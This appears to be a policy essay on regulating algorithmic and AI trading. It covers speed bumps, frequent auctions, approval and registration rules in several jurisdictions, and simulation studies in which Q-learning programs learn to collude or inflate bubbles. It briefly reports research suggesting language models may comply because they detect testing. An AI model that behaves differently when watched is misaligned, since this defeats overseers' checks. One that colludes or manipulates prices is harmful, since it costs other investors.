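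Under US rules, other venues may ignore an exchange's quotes unless traders can reach them immediately. In 2016 the SEC decided that "immediate" could include a tiny intentional delay, as long as it did not interfere with fair access, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation*. IEX became a full exchange that year. Some exchanges that had objected soon planned delays of their own, WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown* reported.

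IEX introduced exchange trading in alphabetical order of stock symbols. A company's symbol has little to do with the cost of trading its shares, so researchers could fairly compare shares that had made the change with those still waiting. Hu (2018) did this in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* and found that trading costs fell on average, with the largest drop in shares that IEX had already traded heavily. Market makers also lost less to better-informed or faster traders. The effect on how well prices reflected new information was mixed.

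Traders also made less use of orders designed to sweep through several exchanges at once, according to Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* (2018). But IEX's change to a full exchange also gave its quotes legal protection, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the delay. Zhu's results add to the doubt about that effect, because market quality improved after IEX's speed bump, but a delay of the same length at another exchange, NYSE American, made little difference.

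Speed bumps can also have unwelcome effects. If a delay applies only to orders that take up an offer, a market maker can see an investor buying elsewhere and withdraw its own offer before the investor's order arrives. Traders with better information may move to exchanges without a delay, where market makers would then quote wider spreads. *Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021) presents a model in which a longer delay can increase how much fast traders are willing to pay for speed.

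### Replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions

In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change, replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions. They argued that races arise because exchanges trade continuously and process messages one at a time. An exchange would instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction like the one that opens trading each morning. All trades in an auction would happen at a single price that matched supply with demand, and it would not matter which order arrived first.

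In the earlier example, a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.01 when their value rises to £10.03. The market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel the offer. If it doesn't, the fast traders have to compete on price. One might bid £10.02, but another can still profit by bidding a little more. With enough competition, the price ends up close to £10.03 and the market maker loses almost nothing.

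Speed matters only for news that arrives just before an auction. If one trader is faster than another by a time d, and auctions take place at intervals of T, the faster one can act on news that the slower one misses in a fraction d/T of cases. For an advantage of 10 millionths of a second and an interval of a tenth of a second, that is:

0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 times

A trader would have little reason to pay for such an advantage. Fast programs could still quote prices, manage risk and split up large orders, and firms could compete by predicting prices better.

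One objection is that the gain is too small to justify rebuilding every exchange. Aquilina and colleagues agree that households need not worry about the cost of races, but they consider a 17% saving important for large investors. They calculated that figure from the profits of London races rather than measuring it in a trial. They assumed that market makers would pass on their savings through narrower spreads, and they left out the cost of changing over.

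Investors would also have to wait for the next auction without knowing its price. A tenth of a second hardly matters to someone buying shares for retirement, but it could matter to a firm that needs to hedge one trade with another on a different exchange. If only some exchanges held auctions, prices on the others would keep moving between auctions. A tenth of a second is almost 300 times as long as IEX's delay, so the SEC's decision about IEX does not settle whether quotes at an exchange that holds auctions would have legal protection.

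Competition between exchanges may not be enough to make them reduce the value of speed, even if investors would benefit. *Will the Market Fix the Market?* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) points out that all 13 US stock exchanges traded continuously in early 2019. In its model, competition keeps trading fees low, but exchanges still earn money by selling fast data and space for traders' computers close to their own. An exchange that made speed less valuable would lose some of this income.

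### Charging machines or making speed less valuable

Canada's charge applied to a machine's activity, while frequent auctions would change the rule that makes being first profitable. The difference matters because market makers and the traders who race against them often use similar technology, and a single firm may both make markets and race.

A charge per message costs market makers more than other traders because they revise their offers all day. The message-intensive traders in Canada sent about 50 messages for each trade. A trader who only takes outdated offers can send far fewer, and gains if market makers respond to the charge by updating less often. The charge also doesn't change the order in which messages arrive, so the fastest trader still wins. Italy's exemption for market makers deals with part of this problem, but the authorities have to decide who counts as a market maker.

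A delay or an auction reduces the profit from being slightly faster and leaves market makers free to revise their offers. It therefore seems, on the evidence so far, a more promising way to reduce the cost of races than a charge on all messages. This is not settled, because the best results for delays come from one exchange whose legal status changed at the same time. Someone who cares most about the costs very large investors pay could reasonably prefer Canada's charge.

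Whether a trading program can be trusted has little bearing on this choice. A program that takes outdated offers profits at other traders' expense even if it is thoroughly tested, supervised and free of errors. Germany requires high-frequency traders to be licensed, which can check that a firm is competent and controls its systems, but a competent firm still has the same reason to race for those offers.

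A retail customer's AI agent would usually lose to faster traders. A language model that takes several seconds to read the news cannot cancel an offer to sell shares before a program that reacts in millionths of a second accepts it. If auctions were held every tenth of a second, the agent would still be too slow to cancel, but the fast traders would have to bid against each other for its shares, so it would probably sell them for close to their new value.

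## Laws that require approval or registration of trading algorithms

Some laws apply to a trading program or its owner before any trading starts, unlike message charges and speed bumps, which apply to orders whatever program sent them. Some of these laws require approval, meaning that somebody checks the program and can refuse it. Others require only registration or a report, so that the authorities know who is trading and how. Germany, the European Union, India and China have all introduced such rules since 2013, while the US futures regulator proposed some and then withdrew them. Most of these rules rely on a program staying the same long enough to be tested, which an AI agent may not do.

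### Germany's licences and labels

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act took effect on 15 May 2013. It required firms that traded their own money at high frequency to have a licence, and German firms without one had until 14 November to apply. BaFin, the country's financial regulator, explained in *Frequently asked questions relating to the High-frequency Trading Act* (2013) that even a private person could need a licence if they traded this way as a business.

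BaFin's *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014) sets out the other duties. Exchanges must charge extra for excessive use of their systems. Traders must keep a reasonable ratio of orders to completed trades, measured for each security over a month, or an exchange can suspend them for up to six months. The authorities that supervise exchanges can demand a description of any trading algorithm and can prohibit a strategy, but they do not have to approve either beforehand.

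Traders must also give every order that a program generates a label identifying the algorithm behind it. According to *Algo Flagging* (2014), a guide from the German derivatives exchange Eurex, surveillance staff could once question the trader directly responsible for an order, but they often could not tell what had caused an order generated by a program. The label covers the whole chain of automatic decisions that led to the order. A program needs a new label if the firm changes an instruction in a way that alters the program's behavior, but not if it only gets the same index value from a different supplier. A program needs two labels if it prices a share from its home market when that market is open and from futures when it is closed.

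The number of labels can grow quickly. A program that can use any of its five instructions in any order, each at most once, has 325 possible chains. In one of Eurex's examples, a firm's system assigns a new number whenever the program takes a new path. FOW's *Algo flagging looms large in Germany* reported the objection that even a minor change to a program's settings can greatly alter its orders, so regulators would struggle to say when its behaviour was new. Numbering each new path does not solve this problem, but it lets investigators group the orders that came from the same logic.

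### Testing and sign-off in the European Union

The German law drew on drafts of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, according to BaFin's *Algorithmic trading and high-frequency trading* (2020). MiFID II has applied since 3 January 2018. Under its *Article 17 Algorithmic trading*, firms that use algorithmic trading must notify their national regulator, which can ask about their strategies, limits and tests but does not approve each program. Under the accompanying technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a person chosen by the firm's senior management gives that approval.

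Before a program trades, the firm must test it away from the live market. The tests should check that the program behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and still works under stress. The firm must then limit the number of securities the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. These limits should be cautious even if the program has done well on another exchange.

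Once the program is running, pre-trade limits must block orders with extreme prices or sizes and cap the number of messages. Another control counts how often a strategy repeats. After a set number of repeats, it switches the system off until a designated employee restarts it. A control like this would probably have stopped Power Peg, the old code that kept buying shares at Knight Capital. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must have a kill switch.

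Every year the firm reviews its programs and controls and writes a report, which its senior management must approve. It must also test that its systems can handle twice the highest daily message volume of the previous six months.

Under the standard, a firm sets its risk limits partly according to how long it has traded by algorithm and how much it relies on outside suppliers. The limits apply however good the firm's record is. A firm can let a blocked order through only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

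### How European supervisors apply the rules to AI

Neither MiFID II nor the technical standard mentions AI. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives national supervisors non-binding guidance on how to apply both. Under this guidance, if a program chooses an order's price, the rules apply even if a trader approves the order.

Firms must retest a program after any "material change", one that may alter its behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. ESMA's examples include new decision rules, a new outside supplier and retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Compliance staff need a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, so the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

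A trading firm that buys an AI system from another company remains responsible for it. The firm must understand the system well enough to control it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. Meeting these requirements could be difficult if the system is a language model that the supplier updates without notice.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk, currently adds few requirements for trading algorithms. Its strictest duties apply to uses it lists as "high-risk", which do not include algorithmic trading, although the EU reviews the list every year. An agent that deals directly with people may still have to meet the act's transparency rules.

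Exchanges have begun to ask for more detail. Eurex's *MiFID II/MiFIR order flagging requirements* (2026) tells members that from 9 November 2026 they must file every substantial update to an algorithm, state that they have tested it and say where. Members make this declaration themselves, so the exchange gets a record of the change but no independent check. From 2027 Eurex will also ask members once a year to explain their testing methods.

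### The US plan to register traders and inspect their code

In the United States, the flash crash and Knight's failure prompted the futures regulator, the CFTC, to consider new rules. In 2013 it asked the industry more than 120 questions about automated trading, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. The CFTC's resulting proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT, combined risk controls with greater transparency.

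Under the CFTC's proposal, firms that traded futures with their own money through a direct connection to an exchange would have had to register and to limit the size, price and rate of their orders. The CFTC expected about 100 firms to register. The argument for registration was that some of the fastest traders had no customers and were not registered with the CFTC, which therefore had less power to set standards for them or inspect their records.

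The most controversial part concerned source code. Each firm would have had to keep a store of its code, with a record of every important change and the reason for it. National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading* explains that the CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected it on request. At the time, they needed a subpoena, a legal demand that a firm can challenge in court. DTN's *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015) reported that Chris Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, said he knew of no other industry in which the government could see a firm's intellectual property and future plans so easily.

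Firms had good reason to worry, since a leak could let rivals copy a strategy or trade against it. But this objection applied only to the power to inspect source code, which the CFTC could have dropped while keeping registration. A revised version in November 2016 partly addressed the objection by requiring a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners before officials could see source code. It also limited the rules to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day.

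The industry still objected that the rules were too prescriptive, could duplicate existing controls and would cost more than they were worth, as the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records. The commissioners voted three to two on 25 June 2020 to withdraw the plan, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* (2020).

On the same day they voted four to one to propose three general principles, which the CFTC adopted that December. The principles, as FindKnowDo's *Federal Register* (2020) summarises them, require exchanges to have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions, apply pre-trade limits to all electronic orders and promptly report serious disruptions to the CFTC. They leave the details to exchanges and apply equally to orders from people and programs.

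According to a statement published with the withdrawal in the Federal Register (2020), the principles added little because an existing rule already required exchanges to control the risk of disruption. The statement called inaction unacceptable because most trading was now automated. In the stock market, the Market Access Rule requires brokers to check orders, but it doesn't require anyone to approve or register the programs that send them.

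### India's approval of algorithms for retail investors

A circular issued by India's securities regulator, SEBI, on 4 February 2025 sets rules for ordinary investors who trade through a broker's software connection. A broker can offer these customers an algorithm only after the exchange has approved it, and needs approval again to change it. Every order from an algorithm carries an identifier from the exchange, and the exchange can use a kill switch to stop orders with that identifier. The broker handles customers' complaints even if another company supplied the algorithm.

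Customers who write their own programs must register them only if the programs exceed a speed that the exchanges initially set at 10 orders per second. Orders from slower programs carry a general tag. The customer must also connect from a fixed internet address so that the broker can trace the orders.

SEBI is stricter about "black box" algorithms, whose logic the customer cannot see or reproduce. The provider must hold a research analyst's registration, which India requires of people who recommend investments, and must keep a research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again. The provider of an algorithm that only splits a large order according to a published rule doesn't need this extra licence.

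SEBI first planned to apply the framework from August 2025 but postponed it to give brokers more time. It set interim deadlines for brokers to register algorithms and take part in test sessions. From January 2026, brokers that missed these deadlines could not sign up new customers for this kind of trading. The whole framework was to apply to every broker from 1 April 2026.

### China's reports before trading

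China requires people who trade shares by program to report before they start, but it doesn't require official approval of the program. The securities regulator's rules took effect on 8 October 2024 and cover all such traders, including individuals. Before the first trade, a customer must tell the broker about the account, the size and source of its funds, the type of strategy, the highest order rate and the software. The broker checks these details and passes them to the exchange. The customer can start trading only after receiving confirmation, and must report any significant change.

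Detailed rules from China's stock exchanges followed on 7 July 2025. They treat an account as high-frequency if it sends and cancels at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day. The daily test can apply to a program that is never very fast, since 20,000 orders over the four-hour trading day averages only 1.4 a second.

High-frequency traders must also report the location of their servers, their test results and their emergency plans. Exchanges can charge these traders higher fees and watch them more closely. China introduced similar rules for futures in October 2025, and in January 2026 it extended reporting to foreign investors who trade through Hong Kong.

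### An agent that rewrites its strategy each night

In a hypothetical case, a customer gives a language-model agent money to invest through a broker. The agent sends about 40 orders a day, never more than two in a second. Each night it studies its results and rewrites the program that will choose the next day's trades.

| Market | Before the agent first trades | After each nightly rewrite |
|---|---|---|
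| European Union | The broker probably has to test the agent and approve it | New tests and a new sign-off if the agent's behaviour or risks may have changed |
| United States | Nobody has to approve or register the program, but the broker checks its orders | No new approval |
| India, if the customer wrote the agent | No registration, because the agent is slow, but its orders carry a general tag | No new registration |
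| India, if a company supplies the agent and hides its logic | The provider registers as a research analyst and the exchange approves the agent | New registration if the logic has changed |
| China | The customer reports the account, funds, strategy and software, and waits for confirmation | A new report if the change is significant |

The answer is least certain in Europe. ESMA says that a firm that executes orders from another market participant's algorithm is itself trading by algorithm and must meet the technical standard. That probably makes the broker responsible, but it is less clear whether "market participant" includes a private customer with an agent. If it does, a broker with 10,000 such customers would have to sign off up to 10,000 new strategies a day, or 2.5 million in a year of 250 trading days. No person could review that many, so the broker would have to automate the tests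 or stop the agents from rewriting their strategies.

In India, two agents that make identical trades can face very different rules depending on who wrote them, because someone who buys a hidden strategy needs more protection than someone who wrote their own. But a customer who asks a general chatbot to write a trading program fits neither description well, since they chose the goal and can see the code but may not understand it.

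The agent is far too slow to meet any of the speed tests. Those tests are a sensible way to identify programs that could overload an exchange or win races against other traders, but they don't measure how predictable a program is, and they apply to each customer or account separately. If 5,000 customers use agents built on the same model and each agent sends one order in the same second, the market receives 5,000 similar orders, yet every agent is below the Indian and Chinese thresholds.

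### Whether approval still means anything

Approving a program involves a prediction about how it will behave, and the prediction becomes less reliable each time the program changes. Suppose each nightly rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a strategy that does serious harm. The chance of at least one such strategy in 250 rewrites is:

1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 22%

Approving the first version barely reduces this chance. If automatic tests caught nine out of ten harmful versions each night, it would fall to about 2.5%. Repeated testing can therefore help, provided that the tests remain effective as the strategies change. That is hard to ensure with language models. The AFM cites research suggesting that a model may follow the rules partly because it detects that it is being tested.

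A firm could instead approve the method the agent uses to rewrite its strategy, and treat each new strategy as a routine adjustment. This would avoid daily sign-offs, but small adjustments can add up. Suppose each nightly rewrite changes 2% of the agent's decisions in a standard set of market situations, and the firm retests the agent after a change of 10%. The firm will never retest if it compares each version only with the previous night's. Comparing it with the last fully tested version would lead to a retest after the fifth rewrite, if each rewrite changes different decisions.

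Inspecting source code, the power that drew so much opposition to Regulation AT, would also reveal less about this kind of agent. An official could read all of a learning program's code and still not know what it would buy tomorrow, because its strategy also depends on its training data and results. This agent's nightly program might be readable, but the official would have to read a new one every day.

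Supporters of approval could reply that the law should limit how often an agent can rewrite its strategy. If the agent could do so only once a month, the broker would have 12 versions to check each year. A market maker would lose a lot under such a limit, because its program has to adapt to changing conditions. A customer saving for retirement would probably lose very little, so the limit seems reasonable for retail agents unless their providers can show that daily changes improve results.

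Other parts of these laws require controls that work equally well on every version of a strategy, such as a kill switch or an order cap that the agent can't change.

Registration also remains useful if the firm keeps a copy of each version. The AFM wants firms that use learning programs to record every version, round of retraining, change to the program's goal and human intervention. For a language-model agent, the record would also need to include its instructions and the text it read, or investigators could not work out why it placed an order. Even then, they might be unable to reproduce the decision if the supplier had withdrawn the model.

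### Evidence that the rules reduce harm

There is little evidence that approval or registration has prevented serious failures, partly because such failures are rare. Suppose they happen at random about once every five years without a law and once every ten years with one. Over eight years, roughly the time MiFID II has applied, the chance of seeing no more than one failure is 52% without the law and 81% with it. Eight years with no failures, or with only one, would therefore be weak evidence about whether the law had worked.

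The clearest test so far is Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion basket in May 2022, in which limits mattered more than any approval of the program. The error happened in London, where the UK had kept the EU's rules on algorithmic trading after Brexit. The rules did not prevent the error, but blocks of the kind they require stopped more than half of the basket by value. The New York desk's limit would have stopped the whole basket, although US rules don't require approval of algorithms.

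The error led ESMA and national supervisors to examine firms' pre-trade limits in 2024, six years after the rules took effect. They found that most firms had built such limits into their trading, but that practices often differed and were "not always robust". The review shows that firms can have a required control without setting it well, but it doesn't measure how many errors the controls prevented.

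China's regulator has published more encouraging figures. In July 2024 it said that the number of high-frequency accounts had fallen by more than 20% since the start of the year, to about 1,600, and that cases of abnormal trading had fallen by nearly 60% in three months. Reporting had begun in 2023, before the main rules took effect, so it may have contributed. But the regulator was also putting pressure on computer-driven funds in other ways. The figures also measure accounts and alerts rather than investors' losses, so they can improve when traders slow down to stay below an alert threshold, even if other investors are no better off.

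## Learning algorithms that collude or manipulate prices in experiments

A regulator could approve two learning programs separately and still miss harm that arises only when they trade with each other. The finance economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this risk in simulated markets. Their programs learned to make nearly as much profit as a cartel would and, in later experiments, to push prices away from their true value.

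### How Q-learning works

The experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each state (what it observes before it acts, such as the latest price) and a column for each action (a choice it can make, such as buying a certain number of shares). Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total profit from taking that action in that state and making the best choices afterwards.

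After every action, the program revises one cell:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next state)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ makes future profits count for slightly less than immediate ones. The main experiments set α at 0.01 and ρ at 0.95. Suppose the estimate for buying 400 shares in a certain state is $200. The program buys them, makes $30, and reaches a state in which the best action has an estimate of $210. The new estimate is:

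0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × (30 + 0.95 × 210) ≈ $200.30

The change is small because one good trade may be luck. With α at 0.5, the estimate would jump to about $215, but it would then swing with every result.

A program that always chose the action with the highest estimate might never find out that another was better. The programs in the experiments therefore sometimes explore, which means picking an action at random, and otherwise exploit what they have learned. The chance of a random action starts at 100%, falls to 61% after a program has encountered a given asset value a million times, and is below 1% after ten million.

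### A simulated market with two informed traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market for an asset that expires at the end of each period and pays its true value. In the main version, two Q-learning programs receive that value before they trade. Noise traders buy or sell at random, like people who suddenly need cash. Contrarian investors ignore news and buy more as the price falls below its long-run average. A market maker sees the combined orders of the programs and noise traders but cannot tell them apart. It sets a price that trades off holding a large position against mispricing the asset.

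Each program observes the current value, the previous value and the previous price, but not the other program's orders. With 10 possible values, 31 price levels and 15 order sizes, its table has 46,500 cells.

The study compares the programs' profits with two benchmarks. Suppose the asset is normally worth $100, both programs know it is worth $112 this time, and each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

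| Behaviour | Shares each program buys | Price | Profit of each program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own immediate profit | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| The two act as a cartel | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |

A cartel is hard to maintain because either program could buy 4,500 shares instead and earn $20,250, which would leave the other with $13,500. The study measures collusion by how far profits rise from the competitive benchmark towards the cartel's:

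(actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

With little noise and many contrarian investors, the average was about 0.75. In the example, each program would then have bought 3,500 shares at $107 and earned $17,500. The programs in the experiment earned about 10% more than competing traders would have.

As noise increased, this measure first fell and then rose again. According to Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra, the programs colluded when noise was low or high, but not in between. The original study, however, found profits above the competitive level throughout the range of noise.

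Greater collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid. In the example, the price is $5 below the true value when the programs collude, compared with $4 below if they competed. The study measures how informative prices are by comparing the variance of the programs' orders with that of the random orders. When the programs' combined purchases drop from 8,000 shares to 7,000, this measure falls by about 23%.

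With low noise, each program earned about 54 units a period, all from contrarian investors. With high noise, the programs earned about the same, but contrarian investors lost 88 units and noise traders lost 20. With extreme noise, contrarian investors gained 16 units and noise traders lost about 125. The market maker roughly broke even each time. Informed traders make money even when they compete, so collusion added only about 5 of the 54 units each program earned in the low-noise market.

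### Punishment after a large price move

When noise is low, an unusually large order visibly moves the price. The programs learn to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. In the example, a program that broke away from the cartel would make a one-time gain of $2,250. If both programs then competed for two periods, it would lose $2,000 in each, or about $3,700 after discounting. Breaking away is profitable only if it raises the chance of this punishment by less than about 61 percentage points.

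Noise weakens the threat. If random orders often move the price by several dollars, a price of $107.50 instead of $106 is weak evidence that anyone broke away. Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational traders could not sustain this kind of collusion when noise is high or contrarian investors are scarce. When contrarians are scarce, the market maker concentrates on setting an accurate price. Informed traders then hold back to avoid revealing what they know, so little can be learned about their orders from prices.

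To test for punishment, the researchers added an unexpected random order after training. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5% to 15% led both programs to trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts whatever the order's size, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that. The researchers also forced one program to trade more. It profited immediately, but both programs then traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

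In the most convincing test, the programs could no longer observe the previous price. The collusion measure fell to zero, so the extra profits in the low-noise market depended on the programs' ability to react to past prices.

The programs reach this pattern without reasoning about each other. Aggressive trades do well while the other program is acting at random, so both programs favour them at first. Once both trade aggressively, their profits fall, and so do their estimates of what aggressive trades earn. By occasionally trying other trades, they then find that cautious ones earn more after a moderate price move. As both programs become cautious, moderate price moves become more common, which reinforces the caution. After a large price move, the programs still estimate that aggressive trades earn the most.

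### Learned avoidance of aggressive trades

When noise is high, neither program reacts if the other trades more. Both still trade too cautiously, because bad luck affects their estimates for longer than good luck does.

Suppose an aggressive trade earns 20 on average and a cautious one earns 18, and ignore future periods. If random orders cause the aggressive trade to lose 300, its estimate falls:

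0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (−300) = 16.8

The cautious trade now looks better, so the program rarely tries the aggressive one again and the mistake persists. Equally large good luck, a profit of 340, would raise the estimate to 23.2. But the program would then keep choosing the aggressive trade, and later results would bring the estimate back towards 20.

Large orders are more exposed to this bad luck, so the programs gradually stop placing them. Each program's smaller orders leave more profit for the other, and together they earn more than competing traders would. Dou and colleagues call collusion through this learning error "artificial stupidity" and collusion through price triggers "artificial intelligence". With few contrarian investors, the programs colluded through the learning error whether noise was low or high.

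### Programs that plan ahead

In a second paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji give the programs a planning module, which estimates how today's trades will affect later prices and opportunities. The simulated market now includes trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs who have too little money to correct every mistake in the price.

For example, good news might raise a share's true value from $100 to $104. The programs all buy, and the price passes $104. Trend followers join in and help push it to $110. The programs sell to them at these inflated prices, and the price falls back to $104. The same strategy works in reverse after bad news.

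Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two obstacles to this kind of coordination. Once the price has reached $110, each program has a reason to sell before the others, which could ruin the plan. And if no large bubble forms, the other programs can do little to punish one that didn't do its part. The programs still learned to coordinate, using a more elaborate version of the price-trigger strategy. When trend following was strong, they settled on creating bubbles and then selling together.

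Goldstein considers this more worrying than the first result because it makes prices more volatile as well as less informative. It also depends more on who else is in the market. With few trend followers, the programs would have nobody to sell to at $110, and well-funded arbitrageurs could sell as soon as the price passed $104.

### Collusion without agreement or intent

Authorities look for communication or intent partly because people find it hard to sustain collusion without talking. The experiments weaken that reasoning, because the programs sent no messages and their designers asked each one only to maximise its own profit. The planning programs also differ from the spoofer who placed fake orders in 2010, in that the programs profit from real trades.

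Critics question whether "collusion" is the right word. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that colluding means making a secret agreement, and asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, so that traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing and each could gain for a while at the others' expense by breaking away.

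Brown's objection applies more strongly to learned avoidance than to punishment. A trader who becomes too cautious after a run of bad luck has done nothing that regulators normally forbid. Dou and colleagues accept that learned avoidance may not count as collusion under the definition used in earlier research on pricing algorithms. Punishment, which responds to competition by making it unprofitable, looks much more like the behavior of a cartel, whether or not anybody planned it.

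An earlier version of the paper cites the legal and economic work of Joseph Harrington, who asks whether the law should define collusion as high prices sustained by reward and punishment, without requiring an agreement. That definition could cover the price-trigger strategy but would not cover learned avoidance.

A rule based only on profits would cover both, but would be very hard to apply. In the example, the harm is that each program buys 3,500 shares instead of 4,000. Buying fewer shares is legal, and an honest trader may do so to limit risk. The researchers can identify the competitive amount because they built the market and know the asset's true value. A regulator would have to estimate the competitive amount and the true value, and the firm could dispute those estimates.

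Regulators could also look for intent in a firm's own decisions. If a firm tests its program, finds that it punishes competition and keeps using it because it is profitable, a court could examine that choice. This would not help if the firm never tested the program, so the law might also need to require testing.

### Possible remedies

The usual limits on trading programs could make the first kind of collusion worse. An order cap of 3,000 shares would force both programs in the example to trade exactly as a cartel would. Position limits are more promising against planned bubbles, because the programs must buy heavily before they sell.

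Regulators could also limit a program's memory. Removing the previous price from memory ended the price-trigger collusion, but Dou and colleagues warn that simpler programs may be more prone to learned avoidance. In the earlier version of the study, programs that gave more weight to recent results earned higher collusive profits in noisy markets. Limiting memory might therefore end price-trigger collusion but strengthen collusion through learned avoidance.

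Requiring firms to use different programs might reduce collusion. The programs in the main experiments share the same design and settings, and Dou and colleagues compare a supplier shared by several firms to the hub of a "hub-and-spoke" cartel, where the hub coordinates its customers even if they never talk to each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* notes that a market can produce accurate prices when traders make independent errors, but may not when they all make the same ones. But *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), a study of pricing programs, finds that differences in technology can increase collusion.

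Firms may also lack a reason to improve their programs. In one extension, the programs could choose how much weight to give new results, which affected how accurately they learned. They settled on less accurate settings, even though one program could have gained by improving alone. If every firm upgraded, competition would remove most of their profits.

As the number of programs rose from two to nine, the collusion measure generally fell and the market became more efficient. But the possible gain from collusion grows with the number of traders. In the example, a perfect cartel of two earns 12.5% more than two competitors, while a perfect cartel of nine would earn almost 2.8 times as much as nine competitors. Regulators therefore cannot assume that collusion among several firms is harmless just because it is incomplete.

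A regulator could require firms to test a learning program before using it, as the researchers did, by moving the price unexpectedly and checking whether the program trades more aggressively. This seems the most practical of these remedies for the price-trigger strategy, since it doesn't require an estimate of the competitive profit. The test would need a realistic simulator and copies of the rival programs, which competitors would be reluctant to share. A program might also trade more after a price move for legitimate reasons, so a positive result should lead to further investigation rather than an automatic ban.

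### Whether the results hold in real markets

Goldstein argues that the results are credible for real markets because the programs cannot distinguish an experiment from a real market. People may behave differently when they know researchers are watching, but a Q-learning program updates its table the same way in both settings. The argument is sound for these programs but would not extend to a language model that can detect a test.

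It also doesn't show whether the simulated market resembles a real one. Both programs know the asset's exact value, see it confirmed after every period and face the same conditions throughout. In a real market, informed traders often disagree about what a share is worth, and they don't learn its true value right afterwards. A new firm can also enter and take the profits that the others have left. In slides for the same forum, Goldstein (2026) says that human traders may keep an advantage over AI in many cases, which would give colluding programs more competition.

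The researchers trained the programs until every program's strategy had stayed the same for a million periods in a row, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second during US trading hours, the shortest run would last more than three years and the longest about 8,500. In a discussion of the paper, Yang (2025) asks whether firms train programs for so long, whether they have enough data and whether market conditions would stay the same.

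Firms can save time by training their programs in a simulator, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on product pricing, did so because Q-learning is too slow for a live market. But the two programs in the trading study learned together. If rival firms train separately, each program practises against an imitation of the other, and the cautious pattern may break down when the real programs trade against each other.

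The slowness may also be specific to Q-learning. It treats every cell in its table separately, so learning about an order for 400 shares doesn't improve its estimate for an order for 410. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes pricing algorithms that use the relationships between similar actions and strategies, which Q-learning ignores. If such methods also work for trading, the billions of periods in these experiments will be a poor guide to how quickly programs could learn to collude.

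The results are fairly robust within the simulated market. Collusion continued when the researchers changed the learning rate and the pace of exploration, gave the programs different learning rates, or had the market maker use Q-learning too. Giving the programs a longer price history strengthened the price-trigger strategy. None of these changes tests the assumption that the programs know the asset's true value.

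Other researchers argue that some apparent collusion comes from the way Q-learning programs experiment. Xavier Lambin, for instance, traces it to programs trying new actions at the same time. Each may then record the result as the effect of its own action, though it depended on both. Dou and colleagues reply that much of this work restricts what the programs can learn, and that their own programs are more capable. Their reply is persuasive for the price-trigger strategy, given the tests for punishment, but weaker for learned avoidance, which comes from a learning error that better programs might correct.

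More advanced programs can improve a market. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) used neural networks in a simulated market based on data for ten US shares. The programs made the market more efficient and more liquid, though less so than perfectly informed traders would have. They fell short partly because each program's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from.

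That study prevented collusion by hiding any information that depended on past trades, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results. It does suggest comparing markets with and without trading programs. Dou and colleagues compare colluding programs with competing ones, but a regulator considering a ban would also need to know how the market would work without the programs. In the example, the true value is $112. Collusion leaves the price at $107, but with no informed traders it would stay near $100.

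The best evidence of algorithmic collusion outside a laboratory comes from German petrol stations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* cites research by Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins rose gradually over about two years after stations began to use pricing algorithms. That is far quicker than billions of trading periods might suggest. But petrol stations post their prices openly, and a local market may have only a few stations, so they can monitor each other much more easily than anonymous traders on an exchange can.

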